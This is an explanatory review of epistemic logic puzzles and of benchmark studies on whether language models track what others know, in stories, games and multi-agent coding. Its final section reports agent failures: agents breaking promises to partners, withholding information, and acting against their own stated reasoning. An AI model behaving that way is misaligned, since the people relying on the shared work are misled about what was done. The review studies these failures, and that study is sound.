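Hanabi players choose their moves to inform a partner. In the muddy children puzzle, which logicians use to study knowledge, the children learn just from hearing one another admit that they don't know something. The puzzle extends the earlier example of two diners with sauce on their faces.

### Three children, two of them muddy

Alice, Bob and Carol come in from playing outside. Alice and Bob have mud on their foreheads and Carol doesn't. Each child can see the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy. He then asks them repeatedly whether they know if they are muddy, and they answer truthfully and simultaneously each time.

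Each of the three children, Alice, Bob and Carol, is either muddy (M) or clean (C), so there are eight possible situations. In the real one, MMC, Alice and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean.

1. The father's announcement rules out CCC, which leaves seven.
2. All three children answer "I don't know". A child who saw two clean faces would have known that the mud was on their own, so this rules out MCC, CMC and CCM. Four situations remain: MMM, MMC, MCM and CMM.
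3. Alice sees that Bob is muddy and Carol is clean. Only MMC fits, so she now knows that she is muddy, and Bob reaches the same conclusion about himself. Carol sees two muddy faces, which fits both MMC and MMM.
4. At the second question, Alice and Bob say that they know. In MMM nobody would have known yet, so only MMC remains, and Carol learns that she is clean.

In a group of any size, if m children are muddy, they all find out whether they are muddy at the m-th question, and the clean children find out one question later. *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (van Ditmarsch, 2026) proves this by induction. A muddy child who sees k muddy faces knows that those children would have answered at question k if they were the only muddy ones. When they don't, the child concludes that its own face must be muddy too.

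### Why the announcement matters

The father's announcement that someone is muddy gives the children new information, even though each of them can already see a muddy face. Before he speaks, Alice doesn't know that Bob knows someone is muddy, because if she is clean, Bob sees two clean faces. After the announcement, Bob would know he was muddy if he saw two clean faces. So when he says "I don't know", Alice can conclude that he sees a muddy face, which must be hers because she can see that the third child is clean.

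With three muddy children, the gap in their knowledge is one level deeper than with two. Everyone knows that everyone can see mud, but Alice can't be sure Bob knows that Carol can see some.

Without the announcement, "I don't know" would rule nothing out, because each child would be unsure about their own face in all eight situations.

Van Ditmarsch points out that the father could have ruled out any one of the eight situations, and every child would still eventually find out whether they were muddy. But if he had said "Bob or Carol is muddy", Alice would never have found out about herself. That statement is more specific than "at least one of you is muddy", but its truth doesn't depend on whether Alice is muddy, and neither does anything the others could work out from it.

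### Possible worlds

Logicians describe the puzzle with a set of possible worlds, which here are the eight situations. For each agent, they link the worlds that the agent can't tell apart. Alice's links join worlds that differ only in whether she is muddy, such as MMC and CMC. Eckhardt and Pym (2024), in *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic*, set out the standard definition of knowledge in such a model:

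Agent a knows φ in world w if φ is true in every world that a can't tell apart from w.

Common knowledge uses everyone's links together:

φ is common knowledge in w if φ is true in every world that can be reached from w by any chain of links, including w itself.

Before the announcement, one of Alice's links leads from MMC to CMC, and one of Bob's leads from CMC to CCC, where nobody is muddy. Alice therefore doesn't know that Bob knows someone is muddy, so this fact is not common knowledge, although everyone knows it.

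A public announcement deletes every world in which the announced statement is false, along with its links. Logicians write [ψ]φ for "φ holds after the announcement of ψ":

The formula [ψ]φ is true in world w if ψ is false in w, or if φ is true in w once all the worlds where ψ is false are removed.

The children's answers are also announcements. When Alice says "I don't know", she announces ¬(K m ∨ K ¬m), where K means "Alice knows that" and m means "Alice is muddy".

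An announcement can become false because someone makes it. "I don't know whether I'm muddy" is true when Alice says it at the first question, but once all three children have said it, she knows. Similarly, "It's raining and you don't know it" becomes false as soon as the listener accepts it.

The ideas behind this model come from several fields. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) cites work on common knowledge by the philosopher David Lewis (1969) and the economist Robert Aumann (1976). It also distinguishes public knowledge, the part of common knowledge that someone has openly announced, because it takes much less computation to work out. Jan Plaza developed public announcement logic in 1989, and van Ditmarsch credits Plaza with starting the approach in which announcements update the model.

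The solution depends on strong assumptions. Every announcement must be true, and everyone must hear it and know that the others did. The children must also be perfect reasoners, and this must be common knowledge.

### When a child cannot reason far enough

*Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) drops the assumption of perfect reasoning. It gives each agent a depth, the maximum number of nested "knows" the agent can handle. "Alice knows that Bob knows that it is raining" has a depth of 2. Taking in an announcement uses up some of an agent's depth, and an agent without enough depth for an announcement can't tell whether it happened.

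They prove that with k muddy children, a muddy child can solve the puzzle only if it has a depth of at least k − 1 and knows that it does. This is sufficient if the child also knows that another muddy child has a depth of at least k − 2 and knows of a third with at least k − 3, and so on. A child with enough depth may therefore still fail to solve the puzzle if it isn't sure of the others' depths.

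A child who wrongly assumes that the others can reason well may reach a false conclusion. Suppose Alice is clean, Bob and Carol are muddy, and Bob and Carol cannot reason beyond what they see. Both should know they are muddy at the second question, but they say "I don't know" again. Alice reasons correctly from her assumption and concludes that there must be a third muddy face and that it is hers. Language model agents would face the same risk, since one agent's failure to work something out could mislead others that reason correctly.

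### Recalling the answer or working it out

The puzzle is hard to use as a test because its solution probably appears many times in language models' training data. Maurice Kraitchik published a version about three philosophers with painted faces in 1942, and later versions use unfaithful spouses or coloured hats. An early benchmark, *MindGames* (2023), therefore generated many variations of the puzzle automatically, and models of the time had limited success with them.

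Cheryl's birthday, a related puzzle that became popular online in 2015, shows how much recall can matter. Cheryl tells Albert and Bernard that her birthday is one of ten dates: May 15, 16 or 19; June 17 or 18; July 14 or 16; or August 14, 15 or 17. She then tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day.

1. Albert says he doesn't know the date but is sure that Bernard doesn't either. Bernard would know at once if the day were 18 or 19, since each appears only once. Albert can rule this out only if the month isn't May or June, which leaves five dates.
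2. Bernard says he now knows. He couldn't if the day were 14, which is possible in both July and August. That leaves 16 July, 15 August and 17 August.
3. Albert says he now knows too. In August he would still have two dates to choose from, so the answer is 16 July.

Ordinary software can solve this puzzle. *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) encoded the conversation as public announcements, and two standard logic solvers found the date.

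In *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models*, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2024) gave the puzzle to GPT-4, which solved the original wording in all three attempts. When they changed the names and months but kept the logic, its reasoning was wrong in all three attempts, although one reached the right date by luck. In two of these attempts, GPT-4 referred to May and June, which were not in the new version. This is a clear sign that it was recalling the original puzzle, but the evidence comes from six runs of a 2023 model. Perez-Cruz and Shin add in the bulletin's online annex that they did not explore whether prompts for step-by-step reasoning would help.

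Newer models handle changes of wording much better. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) tested nine models on puzzles with ten participants. They told each puzzle as one of three famous stories (muddy children, wise men in coloured hats, and islanders with blue eyes) or one of four new ones, such as gymnasts finding out who has reached a final. In the full-view puzzles, each participant saw all the others, as in the original. In the partial-view puzzles, each saw a random selection of the others.

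The solution to the three-child example changes if everyone knows that Bob can see Alice but not Carol. Alice still sees one muddy face and one clean one, and all three children still answer "I don't know" to the first question. But Bob would now have given this answer even if Alice were clean, because he couldn't have ruled out mud on Carol. Alice therefore can't work out that she is muddy until the third question. A model that had only memorized the usual solution would answer one question too early.

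The table shows results for four reasoning models from 2025. Each score averages the F1 scores for "Yes" and "No" answers. F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives an answer with how often it gives that answer when it should. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Full view, famous stories | Full view, new stories | Partial view, famous stories | Partial view, new stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
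| Qwen3-235B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The number of rounds doesn't explain the difference. The models solved nearly all the full-view puzzles, which took up to ten rounds, and the partial-view puzzles all took three.

Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models match full-view puzzles to a familiar pattern and have only a limited ability to reason about knowledge. The full-view scores may be evidence of even less ability, because the researchers asked only about the round in which a participant could first be certain. In full-view puzzles, the muddy children reach this point before anyone has claimed to know, and the clean ones reach it just afterwards. A model could therefore get every answer right by saying "No" if anyone had already claimed to know, and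 "Yes" otherwise.

The low partial-view scores are also hard to interpret. The announcement that at least eight of the ten are muddy leaves 56 possible worlds, and the model must work out what each participant would say in each one. Some of the drop may come from the length of this calculation rather than from a special difficulty in reasoning about what others know. Testing the model on an equally long elimination puzzle that doesn't involve anyone's knowledge would help separate these two causes.

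GPT-5-nano scored 0.08 on the new stories, far below the 0.5 or so expected from a coin toss. It probably answered "I don't know" most of the time, as its character had done in the first two rounds. If so, it failed to update on the others' second answers, which had settled the question. GPT-5 did better on the new stories than on the famous ones, although the underlying puzzles were identical. The researchers suggest that the famous stories set off misleading associations, which seems likely.

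The other five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), scored between 46% and 52% on the full-view muddy children puzzle, about what guessing would achieve. The models were prompted to answer before explaining, so a model that wasn't using extended reasoning couldn't work through the rounds first. Such a model's score is probably a poor guide to what it can do with time to think.

The leading models of late 2026 seem to have no published results on partial-view puzzles. They would probably do much better, especially if they could write a program to check the 56 worlds. It is harder to predict whether they would notice mid-task that they need this kind of reasoning, when nobody has presented it as a puzzle.

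### Public announcements and private messages

The formal model predicts that agents should coordinate better after a public announcement than after private messages with the same content. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of Agnes and Bertram, who want to return to base together if a storm is coming and can only send each other messages. Agnes can't be sure her warning arrived unless Bertram confirms it, and then he can't be sure his confirmation arrived. Each message adds one level of knowledge, but no finite number of messages makes it completely safe to act.

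A public announcement avoids this because everyone hears it at the same time. *Common knowledge revisited* proves a close link between common knowledge and simultaneous events. Language model agents often read a shared channel at different times, so even a public message may not become common knowledge until each agent knows that the others have read it.

No published experiment seems to compare public and private messages in language model agents. The nearest evidence comes from *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), in which agents chose whether to attack each other. Letting them send public messages reduced war overall, and some agents proposed rules, such as announcing an attack one turn in advance. But the experiment had no condition in which the same messages were private, so it is hard to say whether it mattered that the messages were public or only that the agents could communicate.

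A proposal in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would test whether agents coordinate better when prompted to state what the others believe and acknowledge what the others know. It leaves for future work the question of whether public signals are necessary.

*Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (2016) uses a more suitable design to model people's choices. Two players learn a fact either from a loudspeaker that both can hear or from a messenger who visits them separately and may tell one player about the visit to the other.

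This design could work for agents with payoffs like those in Cat & Dog. Suppose two agents can each join a project once they hear that it is open. Each gains 10 if both join, loses 10 if it joins alone, and gains 5 if it stays out. As in that game, the risk is worth taking only if the agent is more than 75% sure of the other. An agent would face one of three situations:

- It hears privately and knows there is a 50% chance that the other has heard. It should stay out, because the other will join at most half the time.
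- It hears privately and knows that the other has heard too, but the other thinks there is only a 50% chance that this agent has. It should still stay out, because the other agent is in the first situation and will stay out.
- Both hear in a shared channel, and both know this. Joining is now reasonable.

An agent that joined in the second situation would have considered what the other player knows but not what the other player thinks about it. The experiment would need several wordings, because Hayler and colleagues found in Cat & Dog that merely renaming the actions "red light" and "blue light" made GPT models choose the safe option more often.

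### Checking a conversation against a model of it

Software can use the same logic to follow an ordinary conversation. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, built a checker for replies that rely on something the conversation has already abandoned. It was first released in May 2026 and works in three steps:

1. A language model labels each utterance as one or more of eight kinds of move, such as an observation, a hypothesis, a revision or a question.
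2. Ordinary software updates a map of the conversation. The map records who has publicly committed to each claim, what the claim depends on, which other claims attack it, and whether it still stands.
3. Before a model's next reply goes out, the software traces everything that the reply depends on. If any of those claims no longer stands, it flags the reply.

An observation rules out possible worlds, as the father's announcement does, while a hypothesis only makes some worlds more plausible than others. He and colleagues use the muddy children puzzle to calibrate this part of the system and treat each "I don't know" as an observation.

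In one example conversation, three engineers investigate failed logins and payments. They first suspect that an overloaded data store is causing the login failures. An error code then suggests the reverse, that a login bug is overloading the store by making browsers retry repeatedly. The checker has to drop the first explanation but keep the observations that both share.

He and his colleagues tested whether the map helps models answer questions when facts change. They used five models, mostly from 2024, and compared reading the whole text, reading passages selected by a search (retrieval), and reading the relevant map entries. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the smallest model and for GPT-4o.

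| Test | Model | Whole text | Retrieval | Map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right after all seven edits to a set of premises | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8 | 14.9 | 20.2 |
| | GPT-4o | 16.1 | 24.2 | 34.8 |
| Finding one current fact | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 | 46.3 | 97.5 |
| | GPT-4o | 40.0 | 95.0 | 97.8 |
| Combining several current facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5 | 4.0 | 64.2 |
| | GPT-4o | 6.0 | 13.0 | 73.8 |

The map helped most when a question required several facts, some of which had replaced older ones. In long open-ended conversations, it scored higher than retrieval when the conversation had revised something relevant (an average of 0.25 versus 0.20 out of 1), but the two tied at 0.35 when it had not. This is consistent with the map helping by removing outdated claims.

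As with the table in Clue, the software does much of the reasoning. In the tests shown above, it received the changes in a structured form. When GPT-4o had to extract them from the raw text, the results on the edited premises changed by at most 2.3 percentage points. But those texts state each change explicitly, and people usually don't. In the engineers' conversation, which the researchers wrote, Claude Sonnet 4 with the most helpful prompt labelled 63% of all turns exactly right, but only 30% of the four turns where the discussion changed direction. He and colleagues prove that the software correctly traces the dependencies in the map, but the map will be wrong if the language model mislabels a turn.

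Software may also add little accuracy when the dependencies are clear. Given the correct dependencies in 64 test cases, the checker identified every conclusion that should be dropped when a premise was withdrawn. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it saw only the relevant chain, and 61 when it had to find the chain in about 51,000 tokens of text. The checker's advantage there is mainly speed and cost, since it answers each query in less than a millionth of a second.

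The tests cover what is currently true but not who knows it. Everyone in the engineers' conversation hears every utterance, so the map never has to represent a private message. The partial-view puzzles would be a good next test because the software could keep track of the 56 worlds while the language model interpreted the participants' answers.

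## Tests of whether models track what others know

Researchers have two main ways to test whether models can follow who knows what. They give a model a story and ask what a character believes, or they put it in a game where it must work out what other players know and then act.

### False-belief stories

Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. When Sally comes back, she will look in the basket, because she didn't see Anne move the ball. A reader who keeps track only of the ball will expect her to look in the box.

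The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If she had watched Anne move the ball, a reader could correctly answer "the box" without considering what Sally knew.

Psychologists designed stories to test whether children can track what others know. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later evaluation with 40 newly written stories, in which GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. It also reports that an older model, GPT-3.5, often failed to recognize when a small change to a story changed what a character would believe. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and should believe it contains chocolate. If the bag is transparent, she can see the popcorn and should no longer believe the label.

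*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the classic test stories and their answers are widely available online, so most training data probably include them. A model may therefore answer correctly because it recognizes the story.

### Asking about the same belief in several ways

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations instead of stories. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee while her friends discuss Linda's golden retriever. The model reads the whole conversation and then answers several kinds of question about what Kailey missed, such as what breed she would think the dog is, who knows the breed, and whether David knows it. A model that understood who had heard what should answer them all correctly.

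People answered every question in a set correctly 87.5% of the time. GPT-4 did so 26.6% of the time when it reasoned step by step, and a version from a few months later did so 14.8% of the time. Kim and colleagues call a model's theory of mind "illusory" when it gets some of these questions right but fails others that need the same reasoning.

This standard is demanding, because a model that got each of five kinds of question right 77% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 27% of the time. The people also had an easier task, since they answered three kinds of question in each of 32 sets, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points.

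In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that can identify what a person believes also use that belief to predict and judge the person's actions. In one of their 1,147 two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models must say whether Mary is aware of the mold, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, including results for GPT-5 added later. Guessing would score 50%.

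| Model | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o's judgment score of 15% is far worse than guessing, because it usually judged people like Mary by what the reader knew. The question's wording may explain some of this, since "reasonable" could mean reasonable given what Mary knew or given that the chips were moldy. But Gu and colleagues found that people answered the three questions more consistently, so the wording probably doesn't explain all of it.

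Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness helped a lot in some cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67% to 97% on behavior and from 25% to 84% on judgment, so its errors had mostly come from not using what it could already infer. GPT-4o's judgment score rose only to 42%. This gap between inferring what someone knows and using that inference resembles the belief-action gap in poker, but here the model predicts someone else's action instead of choosing its own.

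### Newer models and what the stories measure

Newer models still make mistakes on the harder story tests. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Kimi-K2 on multiple-choice questions from FANToM. With step-by-step reasoning, the models averaged 41%, 45% and 46%. These scores are averaged over individual questions, so they are not comparable with GPT-4's 26.6% for complete sets.

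Yi and colleagues then gave part of the work to software:

1. The model turns the text into a formal starting position and a list of events, such as one character telling another something.
2. Software checks whether each event was possible and works out its effects.
3. The model answers the question using the resulting record.

All three models then scored about 80%. GPT-4o reached 75% with the first step alone. Yi and colleagues conclude that these tests mainly measure how well models read the text and keep track of events, and to a lesser extent how well they reason about beliefs.

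That depends on what counts as reasoning about beliefs. The software's record includes what each character has seen and heard, which is nearly the answer to "Who knows the breed?" Keeping such a record may be simple bookkeeping, but an agent in a game has to do it too. Yi and colleagues also inspected 40 of GPT-4o's remaining failures on two other tests and found that 27 came from faulty reasoning about a correct record.

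The remaining gap between models and people is probably larger than it looks. Yi and colleagues give 87.5% as people's average per question, but in the original study that figure was the share of sets in which people got every question right.

Evidence from inside a model also suggests that models rely heavily on general abilities in these tests. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied mainly Qwen2.5-14B and found a group of components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. Sally's belief is one such representation, and a photograph of the room from before Anne moved the ball would be another. A later group of components retrieves the answer. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has mechanisms specific to beliefs. A general mechanism could also work for unfamiliar stories,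 so it is not necessarily a weakness.

### The Chameleon

In a game, an agent has to notice for itself that someone's knowledge matters. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) tested this with The Chameleon. Four players see the same list of 16 words, and all but one of them, the chameleon, know which word is the secret. The players take turns giving one-word clues, then vote on who the chameleon is. A chameleon who is caught can still win by guessing the secret word.

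Each player's clue has to convince the others that the player knows the secret word without giving it away to the chameleon. If the list were animals and the secret word were "penguin", the clue "Antarctica" would reveal too much to the chameleon, while "alive" would make the player look suspicious.

The table shows results from 100 games for each model, with the same model in all four seats.

| Model | Players identified the chameleon | Identified chameleon guessed the word | Informed players won |
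| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |

In ten of the 11 pairings, the researchers made GPT-5 the chameleon against one of the other models, and the informed players won between 1% and 6% of games.

Identifying the chameleon was not the main problem. All six models did better than the 25% expected by chance when they played against themselves, although Qwen3 scored only 23% against a GPT-5 chameleon. The informed players lost because

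P(win) = P(identify the chameleon) × P(chameleon guesses wrong)

and the second factor was close to zero. GPT-5 would have won no more games if it had identified the chameleon every time.

When Karabag and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 only the first clue from an informed player, it guessed the secret word about 85% of the time. With all the clues, it guessed the word about 95% of the time, so later speakers could do little to keep it secret.

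The informed players could have won 23% of games by giving clues that contained no useful information and all voting for the first player. They would be right a quarter of the time, and the chameleon would then have a 15 in 16 chance of guessing wrong. This comparison is slightly unfair because the strategy requires an advance agreement, which the agents did not have, and a single player who gave such a clue would look like the chameleon. But it shows how much the informative clues reduced the informed players' chances of winning.

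Telling the models to be cryptic helped only a little. Karabag and colleagues had more success steering the models' internal activity. For Llama, steering cut the chameleon's rate of correct guesses from 86% to 48%, but the other players also identified the chameleon less often (down from 44% of the time to 21%). The other players' wins rose from 6 to 11 in 100 games, a difference that could be due to chance.

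Karabag and colleagues suggest that the models misjudge how much others can infer from a clue, which would be a failure of theory of mind. But the agents may instead have foreseen the risk and given the clue anyway. Asking each agent how likely an outsider would be to guess the word from its clue would help distinguish these explanations. If the true figure were 85%, an agent that estimated 20% would have misjudged the listener, while one that estimated 85% would have made a poor choice despite knowing the risk.

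### When a vote removes the wrong player

Unlike The Chameleon, which ends after one vote, the spy game Undercover-V continues after a wrong vote, so players can learn from the result. Five of its six players receive one word, such as "Earl Grey tea", and the spy receives a similar one, such as "Ceylon tea". At first, nobody knows who the spy is, including the spy. Each round, each player describes their word in a sentence, and then the players vote someone out. The others win if they vote out the spy. The spy wins if they survive until two players are left or if the vote is tied three rounds in a row.

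If the game goes on after a vote removes player 2, everyone knows that player 2 was not the spy. Suppose an agent had put a 50% chance on player 2 being the spy and 10% on each of the other five players, including itself. Player 2's chance should fall to zero, and each of the other players' chances should rise to 20%.

Player 2 must have held the common word, so the agent can also learn about that word from Player 2's descriptions. If they clearly don't fit the agent's own word, the agent should conclude that it is itself the spy.

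Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Latent Intentions*, built an agent that makes part of this inference with a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs. Their study dates from January 2026 but used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Mistral models from 2024. The agent works as follows:

1. It writes general rules based on the players' descriptions, such as "a tea infused with bergamot is probably Earl Grey".
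2. It translates the rules and descriptions into logic, and the prover checks whether each player's descriptions lead to the agent's own word.
3. It guesses the word that the other side holds.
4. After a vote, if the removed player's descriptions did not lead to the agent's own word, the prover checks whether they lead to the guessed word. If they don't, the agent can revise its guess.

The last step makes sense for a spy, who is guessing the common word, because the removed player must have held that word. But the other players are guessing the spy's word, which the removed player never had. A mismatch with the removed player's descriptions is therefore no evidence against their guess, and they should keep it. The scaffold allows this, but it also lets them change the guess if the mismatch seems severe, so the check could replace a right guess with a wrong one.

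Quan and colleagues compared this agent with a basic agent and with one that reasoned about roles without a prover. All three had general instructions to work out who the spy was and to blend in if they were the spy, but the basic agent was not asked to reason through the roles before it described its word or voted. As the spy against the other two types, the basic agent won 23 of 240 games (9.6%), the role-reasoning agent won 33 (13.8%), and the agent with the prover won 41 (17.1%). The difference between the basic agent and the agent with the prover is probably real, but the latter's eight extra wins over the role-reasoning agent could easily be luck. Any real gain is also hard to credit to the prover alone, because only the agent with the prover kept an explicit guess of the other word. The prover itself checks only whether a conclusion follows from rules that the model wrote.

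None of these results shows how well agents learn from a wrong vote. The researchers told the agents in the prompts that the game was continuing because the spy had not been voted out, and did not test them without that line. A future test could measure the update directly by asking for each agent's probabilities before and after the vote, once with the result and once without it.

In one game that Quan and colleagues describe in detail, a basic agent missed an inference even before the vote. Five players had Earl Grey, and each described a tea named after a British nobleman. The agent, which had Ceylon tea, spoke last and described a tea from Sri Lanka. It could have inferred from the earlier descriptions that it was the spy and said something vaguer, such as that people often drink the tea with milk. The other five players all voted against it.

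### Whether story scores predict play

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has the best direct comparison of how well models answer questions about what others know and how well they act in the same situation. Agents in a simulated house have to move objects and open or close furniture, but each can enter only some rooms, knows different facts and can send only a few messages. At the end, the researchers ask the agents what their teammates know. The table shows both scores as average percentages for the four models with complete results.

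| Model | Standard tasks: belief questions | Standard tasks: completed | Hard tasks: belief questions | Hard tasks: completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-Pro | 27.5 | 39.2 | 63.3 | 6.7 |
| Gemini-Flash | 27.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 44.2 | 3.3 |
| o3 | 34.2 | 12.5 | 52.5 | 5.0 |

On the hard tasks, all seven models in the study were much better at answering the belief questions than at completing the tasks, and none completed any hard task in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often report what partners know but can't reliably use it.

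This is less clear on the standard tasks, where both Gemini models had higher task completion rates than accuracy on belief questions. The gap on the hard tasks is also partly a result of how the researchers made them. For the hard tasks, 90% of the examples they showed the task-writing agent were tasks that models had failed to complete. One would expect low completion rates from that method, whatever the models understood.

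Across the seven models, belief scores correlate with completion rates at 0.63 on the standard tasks and 0.25 on the hard ones (calculated from the published averages). With only the four complete models, the correlations are about 0 and 0.95, respectively. There are too few models to say whether one measure predicts the other.

Juneja and colleagues inspected 40 failures and traced 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one, an agent opened a fridge but never told the teammates who needed to know. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could finish when everyone had all the private information, so difficulty moving around or handling objects is unlikely to explain most failures.

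In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) used a simpler game without rooms or messages. They gave two copies of a model different professions and asked them to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. For example, one copy might be a chef and the other a gardener, with the words "oven", "rake", "herbs" and "time".

| What the players know | Word both should choose |
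| --- | --- |
| Each knows the other's profession | Herbs, which suits both |
| Only the chef knows the other's profession | Rake, because the gardener can't know that "oven" or "herbs" suits the chef |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Time, which has nothing to do with either |

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose as expected in nearly all games of the first two kinds. Most of the other 13 models, which were smaller, did so in only about 20% to 30% of games of the second kind. In the third kind, almost every model failed unless the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew, and even Gemini struggled without that instruction.

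A model could fail in the third case without misjudging its partner's knowledge, because "Time" is only one possible way to coordinate. But Rocca and colleagues found that in most of these failures, at least one player had picked the word for its own profession, which its partner had no reason to choose. This is the same mistake as saying that Sally will look in the box, and models that score well on Sally-Anne stories evidently still make it when they play.

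Another approach is to raise a model's scores on story tests and check whether it also improves at other tasks. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, did this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, using special prompts and extra training. When the models then helped simulated users answer questions on subjects such as mathematics and physics, GPT-4o's overall accuracy changed by less than a point, and all four versions of Llama did slightly worse. GPT-4o improved at emotional support. Helping with a mathematics problem may require little knowledge of the user's beliefs, so these results are only weak evidence about games, but they show that raising a model's story scores doesn't always improve its performance on other tasks.

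Liang and colleagues also compared understanding with scores in Hanabi, but they rated interpretations from the games themselves, so they did not test story scores either.

The evidence so far suggests that a low score on simple stories is a reason to expect poor play, but a high score is a weak predictor of how an agent will play. A low game score is also hard to interpret, because an agent can understand the other players and still choose a poor strategy, forget an earlier clue or break a rule. None of the studies in this section tested the leading models of late 2026, which may do much better on both kinds of test.

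Researchers could compare models' performance in games and stories more fairly by turning game records into stories. After a game of The Chameleon, they could give the same model the full list of clues as a story about four other people and ask which one didn't know the secret word. If the model answered correctly but had voted for the wrong player during the game, something about playing had interfered. If it was wrong both times, the inference was probably too hard for it. Researchers could also test what the model expects others to learn by stopping the story after the first clue and asking whether the person who didn't know the word could now guess it.

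## Consequences for coordination and human oversight

Agents that write software or answer questions together also produce public information. One agent may report a failed test or name the file it will edit, and the others should take this into account. Researchers rarely have a correct posterior to compare the agents' beliefs with in shared work, so they mostly read the records of failed runs and classify what went wrong.

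### How often agents ignore or repeat one another's work

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified the failures in 1,642 runs of multi-agent systems. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are now old. The table shows four of the failure categories.

| Failure | Share of all failures |
| --- | --- |
| Repeating a step that was already complete | 15.7% |
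| Acting differently from one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding information | 0.85% |

Although repetition appears to be the bigger problem, the 15.7% can include agents repeating their own steps, so it doesn't show how often they redo another agent's work. The 1.9% may understate how often agents fail to update, because an agent that acknowledges a message and then carries on as before may not be counted as ignoring it.

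*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. Each agent added one feature to its own copy of the same code, and the two could exchange messages but not see each other's edits. Software then combined the changes and tested them. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

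Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failures and assigned each a cause:

- In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work and its partner acted as if that work didn't exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised.
- In 26%, the agents communicated badly, for example by leaving a question unanswered.

The 42% are failures to update, although with only 50 cases the true share could be between about 29% and 56%. The broken promises make these failures harder to judge, because an agent has some reason to discount what an unreliable partner says. Khatua and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training teaches models to distrust claims they can't check, which would hurt their performance here.

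Messages reduced conflicting edits without significantly raising the success rate. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still make incompatible assumptions about what the code should do. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), eight agents each wrote one step of a calculation and had to agree on whether to round at every step or only at the end. As in Hanabi, they lacked a shared convention. They discussed rounding in all ten runs but never agreed, and they failed every time.

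Requirements also get lost between agents with separate jobs. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided software tasks between a planner that reads the full requirements, an executor that edits the code and a verifier that approves or rejects the result. Planners passed on 79% of the most important terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in what the executors typed or received from their tools. The true loss is probably smaller, because an executor can meet a requirement without repeating its wording.

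Groups of language model agents tend to keep the answer that most members start with. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions among open-weight models. When the initial majority was wrong, the group ended up right about 34% of the time. When only a minority began with the right answer, the group adopted it about 30% of the time (both figures are calculated from the published shares). Some of these failures are understandable, because following the majority is often sensible for an agent that can't check the answer. Letting agents search for evidence cut the failure rate from 75% to 36% on two sets of questions. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

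Pitre and colleagues also examined 3,211 failed discussions and a sample of 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, at 35%, but the successful groups were better at correcting them. The study found a failure to recover from an error in 94.9% of the failed discussions, but this is less informative because a discussion that ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover almost by definition.

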